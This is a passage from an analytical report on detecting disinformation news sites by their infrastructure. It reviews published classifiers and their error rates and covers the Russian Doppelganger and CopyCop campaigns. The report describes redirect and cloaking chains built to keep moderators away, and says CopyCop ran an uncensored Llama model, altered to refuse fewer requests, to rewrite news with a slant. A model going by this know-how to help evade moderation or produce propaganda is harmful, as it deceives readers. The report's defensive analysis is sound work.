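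*The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites* (Chalkiadakis, Kornilakis and colleagues, 2021) classifies sites using data about their visitors. The features include a site's popularity rank, its number of visits, how many pages people view and whether they arrive from search engines or social media. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.976 with a false-positive rate of about 6%. But the fake sites came from OpenSources and the real ones were the top news sites on Alexa. The median real site had 9 million visits and the median fake one 349,000, so much of the classifier's performance could come from separating famous newspapers from less popular sites.

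The researchers tested for this by splitting the sites by popularity. The AUC stayed at 0.970 for the less popular sites but fell to 0.925 for sites in the top 10,000. Judging by the published averages, the classifier missed about four in ten of the fake sites in that top group. It would do even worse on a live feed of new domains, because a new domain has no visitors. The researchers had already dropped sites that lacked some of the measurements, and nearly all new domains would lack most of them.

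*FNDaaS* (Papadopoulos and Markatos, 2022), short for Fake News Detection-as-a-Service, comes closer to detecting fake news sites from their infrastructure. It describes a service that would send a list of suspicious sites to a browser extension, which would warn the reader, or to an internet provider, which could block them. Papadopoulos and Markatos took 637 fake and 1,183 real news sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, computed 187 features and kept 35. Only eight of these concern domain and address records. The other 27 come from loading the page, and include its size, its structure and how quickly it appears. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.967.

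The paper gives a "false-positive rate" of 9.9%, but this is an average over both classes and not the share of real news sites wrongly flagged. That share can be recovered. Let x be the share of real sites that the classifier flags and y the share of fake sites that it misses. Real sites make up 65% of the data and fake sites 35%. If the test set had the same mix, the published averages give

0.65x + 0.35y = 0.084
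0.35x + 0.65y = 0.099

with the solution x ≈ 6.7% and y ≈ 11.7%. The version that uses only the 27 page-loading features does much worse: it flags about 5% of real sites but misses 43% of fake ones. Among the million new domains, the full version would find 88 disinformation sites and raise about 67,000 false alarms.

Even this assumes that the classifier treats a plumber's website like a newspaper's, although it was trained only on news sites. In the training data, the median real news page was more than twice as large as the median fake one and had twice as many HTML elements. A plumber's page is presumably small and simple too, so the classifier may mistake it for a fake news page.

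The recorded domain ages are also odd. The median was 0 days for fake sites and 6,197 for real ones, yet the median fake site had been at the same IP address for 815.5 days. These figures can hardly both be true of ordinary working sites. The zeros may stand for lapsed domains or missing records, in which case this classifier too has partly learned to recognise dead sites. In a feed of new domains, all about 0 days old, the age feature would count towards "fake" for every site.

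Papadopoulos and Markatos also tried their classifier on 100 newly rated sites and report an accuracy of 77–92%, but those percentages cover only half of the sites. The classifier labeled 19 sites as fake, and 14 were. It rated 24 as very likely to be real, and 22 of them (92%) were. It rated another seven as only slightly more likely to be real than fake, and six of these were fake. The paper groups these seven with the 19 labeled fake, so 20 of 26 (77%) were fake. It gives no result for the remaining 50. One useful find was a group of similarly designed fake news sites, each named after a US state followed by "catholictribune.com". Operators who build many sites from one template are easier to find than those who build only one site.

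### Newer work follows the visitors

No published study seems to have retrained the 33-feature classifier on fresh data. *Navigating the Web of Misinformation* (Pereira, Greene and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. The team, from Microsoft and Princeton, had data on where users of the Edge browser came from before visiting a site and where they went next. They trained models on 5,558 misinformation domains and 8,874 others, first with these traffic features alone and then with four infrastructure features added: registrar, registrant's country, year of creation and use of a DNS security extension. The best model had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.92 with or without the infrastructure features.

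This suggests that infrastructure features add little information beyond what traffic data provides. It does not prove that they are worthless, because the four might still be useful to someone without browser data, and the year of creation is a crude measure of age.

Pereira and colleagues' classifier did much better in live use than Hounsel and colleagues'. It would have flagged about 800,000 of the 350 million domains in their data, far too many to check, so they looked only at domains with traffic to or from known misinformation sites. In one month this left 31,698 domains, of which the classifier flagged 915. They checked a sample of these by hand and found a precision of 0.78.

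They present this as a tenfold improvement on the earlier 0.05, but part of the gain comes from using a pool of sites where misinformation is more common. In a random sample of 32,292 domains with at least 3,000 visits a month, the classifier flagged 77, of which 54 were correct, and the team estimated its recall at 0.72. That implies about 75 misinformation sites in the sample, or 0.23%, which is 23 times the base rate in the worked example. It also implies a false-positive rate of only 0.07%, far lower than that of any other disinformation classifier described here. Yet at a base rate of 0.01%, the same error rates would give 72 correct flags and about 700 false alarms per million sites.

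The drawback is that the classifier can't detect a site before those visits occur. Its two most important features are traffic to and from sites already on a misinformation list, so it tends to find new sites whose visitors also use the listed ones. The Marlow Falls Courier, with a few hundred readers who arrive from a local Facebook group, would not be in the data.

Other researchers have used links between sites, with a similar limitation. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, advise trusting a prediction only when the domain has a substantial history, with many links from other sites. The most recent test, by Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, uses the sharing of links in Telegram chats. Even with this data, the best model's accuracy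 in classifying domains by reliability fell from 0.63 with the sites' text to 0.53 without it.

### Where judgement comes in

All of these classifiers learned from people's judgments about sites, though none was told which articles are true. Han and colleagues report that OpenSources, whose list underlies much of this research, assessed each site's domain name, "About" page, article sources, writing style, appearance and social media presence. Their own 440 sites include some that OpenSources labeled for extreme bias, conspiracy theories and junk science. Pereira and colleagues used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites on nine criteria of credibility and transparency, and treated any site scoring below 60 out of 100 as misinformation.

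Studies define fake news sites differently. Chen and Freire put sites with a "mixed" factual record among the fake ones. *Finding Fake News Websites in the Wild* (2024) classed a Brazilian site as fake news if a recognised agency had fact-checked one of its stories and found it false. Hounsel and colleagues included satire that readers might take seriously, while Han and colleagues excluded satire. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (2024) cites the lack of accepted labels as one reason so few researchers try to rate whole domains.

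The claim of neutrality is defensible. A trained classifier treats two sites with identical infrastructure the same way, whatever their politics, while a human moderator who reads articles and decides which to suppress might not. Some of the labelling criteria also concern conduct, such as whether a site names its authors and corrects its mistakes, and both left-wing and right-wing papers can meet them.

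But the classifier only reproduces a distinction that somebody else has drawn. If a government replaced the fact-checkers' list with a list of newspapers it dislikes, the same program would use the same 33 features to learn which registrars, hosts and WordPress plugins those newspapers use. It would then flag similar sites without analysing their text. The system's fairness therefore depends largely on the list, which the method does not check. Political views can also influence the results by accident. Carragher and colleagues found that the distinction between extreme bias and unreliability blurred when they looked for new sites.

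Labels of this kind can also be circular. OpenSources assessed sites partly by their domain names and appearance, so names and WordPress themes may be informative to a classifier trained on its list partly because they influenced the labels.

Some of the features are themselves text. The most important feature in Hounsel and colleagues' model is whether the domain name contains a news word, and whether it contains "news" ranks eighth. According to the researchers, names mainly helped to separate real and fake news sites from all other sites, so a high rank does not mean that a word like "gazette" suggests deception. A site's name is still part of what it tells the public. The researchers' list of words for finding new domains also includes "conservative", "christian" and "activist", so a publisher with one of these words in its name was more likely to be examined.

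A site's choice of companies can also carry political information. Han and colleagues describe Epik as known mainly for hosting far-right extremist content. The social network Gab moved there after another registrar, citing Australian discrimination law, dropped it. Gab's use of Epik therefore partly reflects the previous registrar's decision about its content. Cloudflare is popular with controversial sites because it offers free protection against attacks that try to knock a site offline. Of 11 misinformation sites with a known date of attack, seven moved to Cloudflare afterwards. A lawful newspaper at risk of such attacks would have the same reason to use it.

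New publishers have the most to lose from these classifiers. Papadopoulos and Markatos acknowledge "a valid question on how newer or less stable news sources would be treated", but leave it for the organisations that supply the labels to answer. Those organisations can hardly do so, because they mostly rate established sites. In *CRED-1* (2026), a credibility dataset of 2,672 domains, the median domain with a known registration date is 14 years old and the youngest is almost 11 months old. A classifier trained on such data cannot learn how an honest three-week-old newspaper differs from a dishonest one. Security lists cannot fill the gap either, since Google Safe Browsing flagged only two of the 2,672 domains.

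### The price of looking respectable

Hounsel and colleagues expect operators to try to evade detection, and they argue that this will be expensive. An operator can change a WordPress theme or renew an expired certificate at once, but to get an old domain, they must plan long in advance or buy one from somebody else. A longer registration, a certificate from a more reputable issuer and a better host all cost money, and installing the certificate correctly takes some skill. Removing a news word such as "Courier" from the name may lose the site readers, because "Marlow Falls Courier" is more convincing than a random name.

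As with spam, these costs deter people who need thousands of domains more than an operator who needs one. The researchers' main example, a domain's lifespan, is also weaker than they suggest. They call it one of the most predictive features, but it ranks 22nd of 33 in their table, between two other features based on registration dates. A random forest divides importance among overlapping features, so the dates may matter more as a group than their ranks imply. Still, the model relied more on several features that an operator can change in an afternoon, including the WordPress plugins (4th) and the expired certificate.

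In *Expanding Platform Boundaries to Counter False Information*, Doshi and Schmidt (2022) argue more optimistically that a platform can keep such predictions effective by exploiting the low transparency of people who create false information. Doshi also co-wrote the study behind UCL's detector. Their approach would work best if honest registrants were easy to identify, but they no longer are.

Registration privacy was the ninth most important feature in Hounsel and colleagues' 2020 model. They detected it by searching the registrant's entry for words such as "proxy", "guard" and "redacted", which did not distinguish a paid privacy service from a registrar's routine redaction. Now that registrars hide most names, the feature separates very few domains. The registrant's organisation, which ranked 17th, has lost value for the same reason.

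Certificates have also become less informative. A missing or expired certificate used to be a clue, but free certificates and automatic renewal have removed most of its value. *ScamFerret* (2025) notes that modern scam websites often have certificates and may prefer free ones from Let's Encrypt, but millions of honest sites use those too. Industry rules have also shortened the maximum lifetime of all new certificates, so lifetimes vary less and are less useful to a classifier. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared Danish phishing domains with both popular and little-visited ones. It reports observable differences from the highly popular domains, but a new local newspaper's site would be among the little-visited ones.

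The Marlow Falls Courier already avoids most of the remaining clues without spending more, and the laid-off reporter's genuine paper would also show the rest. Switching providers is harder for notorious sites. Han and colleagues found that such sites nearly always returned after losing their hosts or registrars, but the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer had trouble staying online for over two years, and alternative providers tend to charge more. An obscure site that no company has dropped does not have these problems.

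Domain age is the only feature that has remained useful, because nobody can backdate a registration. An operator can get around it by buying several $10 domains and leaving them unused for a year, but a reporter who wants to start a newspaper the month after losing her job cannot wait that long.

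## Doppelganger: copies of real news sites

A copy of a real news site is much easier to expose than an invented outlet like the Marlow Falls Courier, which has no genuine version to compare it with. Der Spiegel knows which domains it owns and can immediately confirm that spiegel.ltd is not one of them. The copy would deceive readers about its publisher even if every article on it were accurate, so the deception can be proved without judging the articles. This makes copied news sites the kind of disinformation site most similar to phishing.

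Russian companies have copied real news sites since 2022, in a campaign that Western researchers call Doppelganger. By February 2024, the campaign had copied at least 17 outlets, including Bild and The Guardian, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024). CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) also lists Le Monde, Der Spiegel and the website of Germany's interior ministry among the copied sites.

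### Copies, invented brands and a store of articles

The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), written by an FBI agent, gives the most detailed public description. Agents examined washingtonpost.pm, which had the Washington Post's layout, logo and trademarks but a different web address. Its articles carried the name and photograph of a real Post reporter, and its menu links led to the real newspaper's site. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that such copies even used the original sites' source code.

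The campaign also runs sites under invented names, such as Across the Line and 50 States of Lie, which pose as independent outlets. The affidavit attributes the copies to two Moscow companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, and the invented brands to another Russian organisation, ANO Dialog. All three worked under the Russian Presidential Administration. The same articles appeared on both kinds of site. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub*, most of the operation draws its articles from a site called Reliable Recent News (RRN).

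*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for The Insider, draws on hacked correspondence between the Presidential Administration and Social Design Agency. The investigation describes a team of hundreds that has had more failures than successes. One folder collected press coverage of the agency's work for the Administration. The agency had good reason to exaggerate its influence there, but the correspondence confirms that the Administration was giving the orders.

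AI has helped the campaign, but copying a web page doesn't require a language model, and the first copies appeared before ChatGPT. Recorded Future (2023) judged that the campaign had probably used generative AI to write some articles, and the affidavit mentions AI-made images and videos in its advertisements. Yet Social Design Agency was also paying for translations, and the FBI found at least 27 invoices for them.

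### From a post to a fake article

Visitors needed the full address of an article to read anything on the copied sites. The domain name alone led to a blank page or an error message, and search engines generally did not list the sites. Fake social media accounts posing as local people posted the article addresses in comments, and the campaign also bought advertisements.

CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that Social Design Agency's Facebook advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks in the European Union after the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023. Meta earned at least $338,000 from them, or about $2.75 a click. A new domain often costs little more than one click, so losing a domain is a small setback.

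The links in posts do not lead straight to a copy. HarfangLab, a security company, identified about 800 accounts on X in June and July 2024 whose links started a chain of redirects. The operators kept replacing the domains in the chain but did not change the method. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) traces a recent version, which was aimed at voters in the United States, Israel and France in October 2026:

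1. A post on X links to one of 16 throwaway domains.
2. The throwaway domain sends the browser to a cloaking page. Such pages treat visitors differently, usually to keep moderators and automated checkers away from the real destination.
3. The cloaking page passes chosen visitors to a redirect server.
4. The server sends them to a fake article on a copy of Walla! (an Israeli news site), Le Parisien or Le Point.

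If X blocks one of the throwaway domains, the operators can post another, and the copy behind it stays online. A detector like the one Hounsel and colleagues tested on links from Twitter would also fail, because it would classify the throwaway domain, which need not look like a news site, and never reach the copy. To reach it, a detector has to follow the chain and pass for an ordinary reader at the cloaking page. But all 16 domains depended on a single cloaking page and a single redirect server, so blocking either would have cut off all three copies until the operators replaced it.

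Few people seem to have followed these links. Over 1,000 automated accounts spread the posts an estimated 150,000 times in three days, but Alethea found little engagement from real users.

### What 48 domains show

The largest recent study of the campaign's infrastructure is DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026*, published in March 2026. DomainTools sells domain monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such monitoring can expose these campaigns. The study examined 48 domains on 34 IP addresses and reports that most of the registrations came in two bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024. Almost all the registrants hid their names, and they usually registered the domains for one or two years. Many of the sites were behind Cloudflare, with servers mainly at Google Cloud, and few if any were hosted in Russia.

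DomainTools says about 60% of the domains impersonate media brands, but 33 of the 48 domains on its own list (69%) imitate a real outlet. Of those, 12 imitate Bild and seven imitate Der Spiegel. The 15 domains that don't imitate a real outlet belong to RRN and the invented brands.

The list is also incomplete. The US Treasury had counted over 60 sites impersonating news organisations when it announced sanctions in March 2024. Washingtonpost.pm is missing from the list, and so are the three copies that Alethea found. The owner of all three copies registered them on 12 May 2025, after DomainTools' second burst and ten months before its report. The bursts are probably real, but a fuller list might show more of them.

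Some of DomainTools' conclusions go beyond its evidence. It treats the 34 addresses as a sign that the operators spread their sites over many servers, but some of these addresses belong to Cloudflare, and several Cloudflare addresses can lead to one machine. It also calls shared nameservers a strong sign of common control, but a match would prove less than DomainTools suggests because Cloudflare gives many unrelated customers the same nameservers. DomainTools describes what a match would mean for the Spiegel, Bild, Süddeutsche and RRN domains ("If nameserver reuse were observed"), but reports no actual match.

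DomainTools also infers institutional backing from the way the operators buy, rotate and replace domains. The affidavit and the hacked correspondence show that the inference is correct, but the infrastructure alone could not have established it. Whalebone's *Fake newsrooms, real losses* describes an investment fraud that operated in a similar way without needing a government to organise it. The fraud used more than 400 domains, many of them look-alike news sites, and its operators also replaced each domain as soon as it was detected.

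DomainTools says that the campaign uses registrars including Cloudflare, GoDaddy, Namecheap, Dynadot and Porkbun, and that no single one dominates. In 2022 the operators had bought some of their domains from a Russian registrar, which was a useful clue to who they were. A detector trained on those early domains would have learned a pattern that the campaign later dropped.

### The seizure of 32 domains

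On 4 September 2024 the US government seized 32 of the campaign's domains. The affidavit quotes the sites' articles at length and calls them propaganda, but its legal case is mainly about payments.

The United States had sanctioned Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official in charge of the campaign, in 2021, and Social Design Agency and Structura in March 2024. The sanctions barred American companies from providing them with any service without a licence, which nobody had obtained. People working for them abroad still leased most of the domains from American registrars or registries, which did not know whom they were serving. US law treats sending money into the country to promote a sanctions violation as money laundering, and the government can seize property involved in that crime, including these domains.

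The affidavit cites trafficking in counterfeit services as a second ground for some of the domains, because those sites displayed registered trademarks such as the Washington Post's logo.

Neither ground requires a court to decide whether an article is false, so in that respect the seizure was content-neutral. But the first ground applies only if the government can link a domain to someone under sanctions, and the second only if a site uses somebody's registered trademark. The Marlow Falls Courier does not use one, so neither ground applies if its owner is not under sanctions.

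Linking the domains to the companies required far more than infrastructure data. The FBI had notes from at least 20 meetings with the Presidential Administration, and it matched Social Design Agency's paperwork to the sites. One invoice from December 2023 listed six files for translation, and their names matched headlines on washingtonpost.pm or fox-news.in. All this took time, and the seizure came more than two years after the campaign registered rrn.world, one of its earliest known domains, in June 2022.

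The campaign recovered much faster. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) found twelve replacement sites, all created within a day. Only their top-level domains changed; 50statesoflie.com, for example, became 50statesoflie.cc. The operators registered some of them seconds apart, moved their old articles across and kept publishing at the same rate. By the end of September, RRN alone had over 31,000 articles, counting each translation separately.

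Eleven of the twelve used Namecheap, which seems to contradict DomainTools' finding that no company dominates. But the two studies may not be counting the same thing, because DFRLab lists Namecheap as the hosting provider, and Namecheap is better known as a registrar. An operator who normally buys from several companies might also use just one in an emergency.

The replacements were easy to connect to the seized sites. They used the same Google Analytics account numbers, which site owners put in their code to count visitors, and some pages still loaded pictures from the old addresses. The names alone were enough to link them, since hardly anyone else has a reason to buy 50statesoflie.cc the day after the government seizes 50statesoflie.com. An automatic search for the 32 seized names under other top-level domains would probably have found most of the replacements within hours.

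A person would still need to check the results of such a search. DomainTools notes that by 2026 someone else had taken over rrn.world and was using it to expose the campaign, so a blocklist that never removed old entries would now block a site critical of Doppelganger.

Replacement sites are still easier to find than to stop. The sites DFRLab names are all RRN or invented brands, so a newspaper's trademark would not have helped stop them, and seizing them on sanctions grounds would require another warrant. The seizure may not have reduced the campaign's readership much either. DFRLab found no sign that the twelve sites spread widely on social media before or after the seizure, and X had already suspended many of the accounts that promoted them.

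### Would the 2020 classifier catch them?

Hounsel and colleagues trained their classifier before Doppelganger existed. The table compares the classifier's main feature types with what is known about the campaign's domains. The counts of names and top-level domains come from DomainTools' list of 48 domains.

| Feature | Doppelganger's domains | Would it still help? |
|---|---|---|
| News word in the name | Three contain "news" | Rarely |
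| Newer top-level domain | 27 use one, such as .media or .beauty; only four use .com | Somewhat |
| Consumer registrar | GoDaddy, Namecheap, Porkbun and others | A little |
| Hidden registrant | Almost all | No, because most domains now have one |
| Recent registration | Replacements less than a day old, but some copies 17 months old | Sometimes |
| Missing or expired certificate | Unlikely, because Cloudflare renews certificates automatically | Hardly ever |
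| Hosting company and location | Cloudflare and Google Cloud | No |
| WordPress theme and plugins | RRN uses WordPress; a copy may show only a blank front page | On some sites |

The most important feature in 2020 was a news word in the domain name. It fails on most of these domains because German newspapers have names like Bild and Welt, which don't contain one. An English word list might also include "guardian" and "daily", but that would catch only two more domains. The site run by the laid-off reporter in Marlow Falls would also trigger the features that still work.

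A classifier that examines pages, like Papadopoulos and Markatos's, might well rate a fake article as genuine if it could load the page. It learned that real news pages are larger and more complex than fake ones, and a page built from Der Spiegel's code is as large and complex as Der Spiegel's own.

### Searching for borrowed names

The strongest clue is that the domain copies a real outlet's name. Of the 33 imitations on DomainTools' list, 21 repeat the name exactly and change only the top-level domain, as in spiegel.ltd and sueddeutsche.cc. Another ten differ from the real name by one character, such as blld.live, 20minuts.com and fox-news.top. The last two, bild-d.beauty and theguardian-com.com, add a suffix to the full name. A short program could find all 33 by comparing new domains with a list of news outlets.

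DomainTools recommends this kind of search in the certificate logs, combining brands with endings that the campaign has used before, such as .media, .agency, .today, .cc and .so. The three copies in Alethea's report, leparisien.fans, lepoint.fyi and walla.ist, are outside the original list and so allow a small test of this advice. All three repeat the outlet's name exactly, but none has a suggested ending, so the search should cover every top-level domain. It should also include more outlets, because none of these three is among the brands on DomainTools' list, although Alethea notes that Doppelganger had impersonated all of them before.

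False alarms depend heavily on the newspaper's name. "Bild" means "picture" in German, "Welt" means "world", and "Spiegel" means "mirror" and is a common surname, so a photographer or a Mr Spiegel could easily own a matching domain. Allowing for misspellings makes this worse. If a name has n letters, a search that accepts one changed, added or missing letter covers up to

25n + (25n + 26) + n = 51n + 26

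other spellings. The three terms count the changed, added and missing letters. For "bild" that makes 230 spellings, which include "bird", "bold", "wild" and "build". "Sueddeutsche" has nearly three times as many, but almost none of them means anything, so few people would register one for an innocent reason.

An exact match with a long, distinctive name may be one of the few clues strong enough to overcome the low base rate. None of these studies measured false alarms, so it is unclear how often such a match would be wrong. For example, a newspaper may have bought the matching domain as a spare, but it can quickly confirm that.

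A domain name that matches a newspaper's does not prove that the site is a copy. Someone has to see the copied page, and if the front page is blank, they have to wait until a link to an article turns up. The domains of the three copies in Alethea's report were 17 months old when the campaign used them in October 2026. They were older than about nine-tenths of the attack domains in Mashood and Nabeel's sample, so a detector that treats age as a sign of legitimacy would have been more likely to miss them. Anyone searching for newspaper names could have found them during those 17 months, but might have had little to show a registrar except the name.

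Name searches cannot find RRN or the invented brands when they first appear, so they miss 15 of the 48 domains. They would also miss the Marlow Falls Courier.

### When the newspaper finds the copy

A newspaper can use its own archive to prove that a copy of its site is deceptive. The New Voice of Ukraine (2026) reported that the staff of a Ukrainian outlet discovered a copy of their site on 24 September 2026. The copy contained material taken on 23 September and one article that the newsroom had never published. The outlet had this proof within about a day of the copying, but it was still trying to get the site removed when the report appeared on 25 September.

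A month later, somebody copied the site of Euromaidan Press, another Ukrainian outlet, to blame Ukraine for a Russian strike on Kramatorsk. *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine* (Shandra, 2026) reported on 29 October that the outlet had taken the fake down. Researchers attribute the copy to Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation that also runs invented local newspapers. A copied newspaper is therefore no longer a reliable sign of Doppelganger, but the victim can prove the deception in the same way whoever is responsible.

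Some copies may also be phishing sites. Ukraine's security agency warned in October that Russia was impersonating official websites both to spread disinformation and to collect personal data, according to Euronews' *Ukraine warns of fake government and media sites tied to Russia* (2026). Data theft is a familiar reason for a registrar to act against a site. If a copy only publishes a false story, the newspaper has to persuade the registrar or hosting company that impersonation is reason enough to act, and the story is online in the meantime.

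## CopyCop: invented local newspapers written by language models

Many actual sites resemble the Marlow Falls Courier. The Boston Times, the Flyover Beacon and Capital City Daily belong to a Russian network that Recorded Future calls CopyCop and Microsoft calls Storm-1516. The network sometimes copies real outlets, such as Euromaidan Press, and *Disinformation update*, by gnidaproject, describes a fake CORRECTIV site at corrrectiv.org, with an extra "r". But the network invents most of its newspapers, so a search for copied names will miss them.

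Researchers link the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016. The first site to attract attention was DC Weekly, which the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that DC Weekly had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts.

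Most articles on the sites are real news rewritten by a language model, which makes the sites look like working newspapers. A few are invented, usually by people. In December 2024, for example, presseneu.de reported that Germany planned to bring in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. *Influence operation exposed* (Hock, Bernhard and colleagues, 2025) found that the two African articles presseneu.de cited as sources were both paid content. Pro-Russian influencers shared the story within hours.

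### From a source article to a published page

CopyCop's operators start with an article from a real news outlet. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) identified many of the sources from picture files, which the operators had copied without changing file names that contained the original headlines. Some names were in Cyrillic and led to the Russian news site Gazeta.ru. The follow-up, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), gives an example of how quickly the operators worked. The Epoch Times published an article about a senator's terrorism warning on 16 May 2024, and a day later the Flyover Beacon and the Harrisburg Chronicle had versions with different headlines and wording but the same picture file.

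A language model may also have chosen the articles. Wack and colleagues found model-generated article scores left in DC Weekly's text. For example, a Fox News story about the US tax authority had a score of 75, with an explanation of why the story mattered.

Next, a model rewrites the article with a political slant. We know this because the operators forgot to delete their prompts. More than 90 articles on a site called Great British Geopolitics included an instruction to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration".

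The operators first used a model from OpenAI, and a DC Weekly article from September 2023 included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it. Two years later, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* concluded that the operators were probably using an uncensored version of Llama 3, which anyone can download from Meta. Uncensored models are altered to refuse fewer requests.

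There is good evidence that the operators run a model on their own servers. Dougan showed French television a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running models locally, and a domain linked to him had a login page for chatting with such models. The evidence that the model is Llama is mainly Dougan's own mention of an uncensored version at a Moscow round table in January 2025. Recorded Future's identification of the exact version is little more than a guess. An article on one of the sites contained a remark that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future took the closest match, a small Llama model with a cutoff of March 2023, and named its two most popular uncensored versions. But a model's output can give the wrong cutoff date, and the operators may not have chosen a popular version. Recorded Future also calls the underlying model Llama 3 in some places and Llama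 3.1 in others.

Because the operators use their own model, they don't depend on an AI company that could close their account. But uncensoring a model can make it worse at following instructions. The sites contain failed attempts to produce JSON, a structured format that lets a publishing program separate the headline from the text.

Finally, WordPress publishes the article under an invented byline. In early 2024 the sites uploaded articles every 60 minutes, which suggests a timer. Recorded Future counted 1,041 fake journalists on the sites from May 2024, nearly always ten per site. Their biographies kept repeating phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist".

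### The registration record

The operators register domains in batches, usually before an election. The figures for Germany come from Recorded Future's *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025), and the others come from its reports on CopyCop.

| Registered | Sites | Audience | What connected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early April 2024 | 12 | US, UK and France | Certificates, a visitor counter and a Russian server |
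| 10–12 May 2024 (nearly all) | 120 | Mostly US | Registration patterns and picture files |
| 21 November 2024 to 5 January 2025 | 94 | Germany | Servers, fake identities and shared articles |
| 29 January 2025 | 35 | US | One server |
| February to June 2025 | At least 141 | France | Servers and email addresses |

The batch that followed Recorded Future's first report, published on 9 May 2024, was probably a reaction to it, although the operators may have chosen the names earlier. The German batch began nine days after the announcement of the election date. Most of those sites were then inactive until 7 January, when 74 of them published 443 posts.

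Recorded Future says it had observed at least 200 new sites since March 2025, including the last two batches in the table. But this total counts web addresses, and some are subdomains, which a domain's owner can create in any number without buying anything. For example, the operators used france-aujourdhui.fr.actus24.fr, a subdomain of actus24.fr, as a mirror, a second copy of france-aujourdhui.fr that stays online if the original loses its domain. On Recorded Future's list of French sites, 37 of about 140 addresses are mirrors of this kind. Removing these and the other subdomains from the 200 sites leaves about 150 domains.

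Mirrors leave no registration record, though they may still appear in the certificate logs. They also reveal a connection between sites, because only somebody who controls actus24.fr can create a subdomain of it, and here that person named the subdomain after another site in the network.

### Working outwards from a known site

The first twelve sites were easy to connect. Three certificates covered eight of them, and one of the certificates also covered a server running Matomo, a program that counts visitors. Each site reported its visits to this server under its own ID number. When Recorded Future sent requests with different numbers, the server accepted 1 to 12 and rejected others, so it was probably tracking twelve sites. The analysts could identify the sites by checking which number each one sent. They also found a server in Russia, hidden behind Cloudflare, that displayed the title "The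 Boston Times" and had previously hosted a fake BBC site.

After Recorded Future published this, the operators left Matomo off their new sites, and so lost their visitor statistics, and moved most of the hosting to the United States. But they kept reusing picture files. Recorded Future found the next 120 sites through those files and similarities in how the operators had registered domains with Cloudflare.

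In Germany, the investigation began with the Kenya story on presseneu.de. Hock and colleagues found two similar sites on the same server that nobody had reported, then worked with gnidaproject, an anonymous volunteer group, to search for others with the same features. The registrants' identities combined random names and addresses, each of several similar-looking Gmail addresses was linked to three sites, and the sites often carried the same articles in different words. The search produced a list of 102 domains.

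In both cases the analysts began with sites already known for false stories. This makes the search much easier because the base rate is far higher, which is also why MANTIS does well in bad neighbourhoods. Both of the other sites on presseneu.de's server belonged to the network, whereas hardly any new domains do.

It also reduces how often someone has to judge whether a story is true. Once investigators had established that one story was false, they used technical records and reused articles to find about a hundred more sites, many of which had not yet published an invented story. Likewise, Recorded Future found that only six of the 35 American sites from January 2025 had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media, so the case against the other 29 depends on who runs them.

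This method's error rate is harder to estimate because none of the investigators report how many unrelated sites their searches returned. The German lists agree closely (Recorded Future has 94 domains and gnidaproject at least 95), but CORRECTIV and gnidaproject worked together, so the agreement is not an independent check.

The German investigation found most of the sites before the network had used them for a false story, which is the aim of infrastructure detection, but it didn't stop the network. CORRECTIV published its findings on 23 January 2025, and a week later nrtv.online, one of the new sites, ran a story accusing two German politicians of helping to steal paintings from a Berlin gallery. The hosting company SIM-Networks told CORRECTIV that it would act only on a court order or a prosecutor's instruction. Hostinger said it was investigating, and Namecheap did not reply.

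### Starting without a known site

A detector with no known site to start from would have had its best chance between 10 and 12 May 2024, when CopyCop's operators registered 120 domains. Sommese and colleagues measured 177,000 new domains a day, which gives about 531,000 over those three days. The 120 CopyCop domains would be 0.023% of them, more than twice the base rate in the earlier worked example. With MANTIS's error rates, a detector would flag 104 of the 120 and about 530 innocent domains, so its precision would be 16%. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision would be 2%. These estimates assume that invented newspapers are as easy to recognise as malicious domains. In Germany, the operators registered only about two domains a day, so the base rate would be much lower.

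The domain names would have helped a little to detect the sites. Of the 94 German names, 11 contain "news" and ten contain "nachricht", the German word for it. Others, such as la-cher.de and kernrecht.de, don't suggest a newspaper.

The batches are more distinctive than the individual sites. In May 2024 the operators bought republicrally.com, republicrange.com, republicripple.com and five more names that start the same way, along with similar series beginning with "conservative" and "policy". Of the 35 American sites they registered on 29 January 2025, 24 used .news. A registry could search for such groups without knowing any of the sites in advance, but the search would also find domain traders and companies launching genuine chains of local news sites.

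Identity checks might also have stopped many of the German registrations without any analysis of the sites' content, if the registrants really combined random names with random addresses. EURid runs such checks on suspicious .eu registrations. The operators of the French sites also left a pattern that a registry can see as domains are registered, since they reused at least 43 throwaway email addresses across about 100 domains. But EURid's detector was trained on blocklists, so it could learn to flag domains like CopyCop's only after some had been blocklisted.

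gnidaproject, in *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network*, noticed a simpler clue. German law requires websites like these to carry an Impressum, a notice that identifies the publisher, and only presseneu.de had one. A program can check for this notice without judging any articles, though only once the page is online. The clue would not last long, because an operator can add a false notice in a minute.

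Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on CopyCop's domains. On the available evidence, a detector with no known site to start from could have listed many of them, but a person would have had to pick them out from a larger number of innocent sites.

### What Dougan's files confirm

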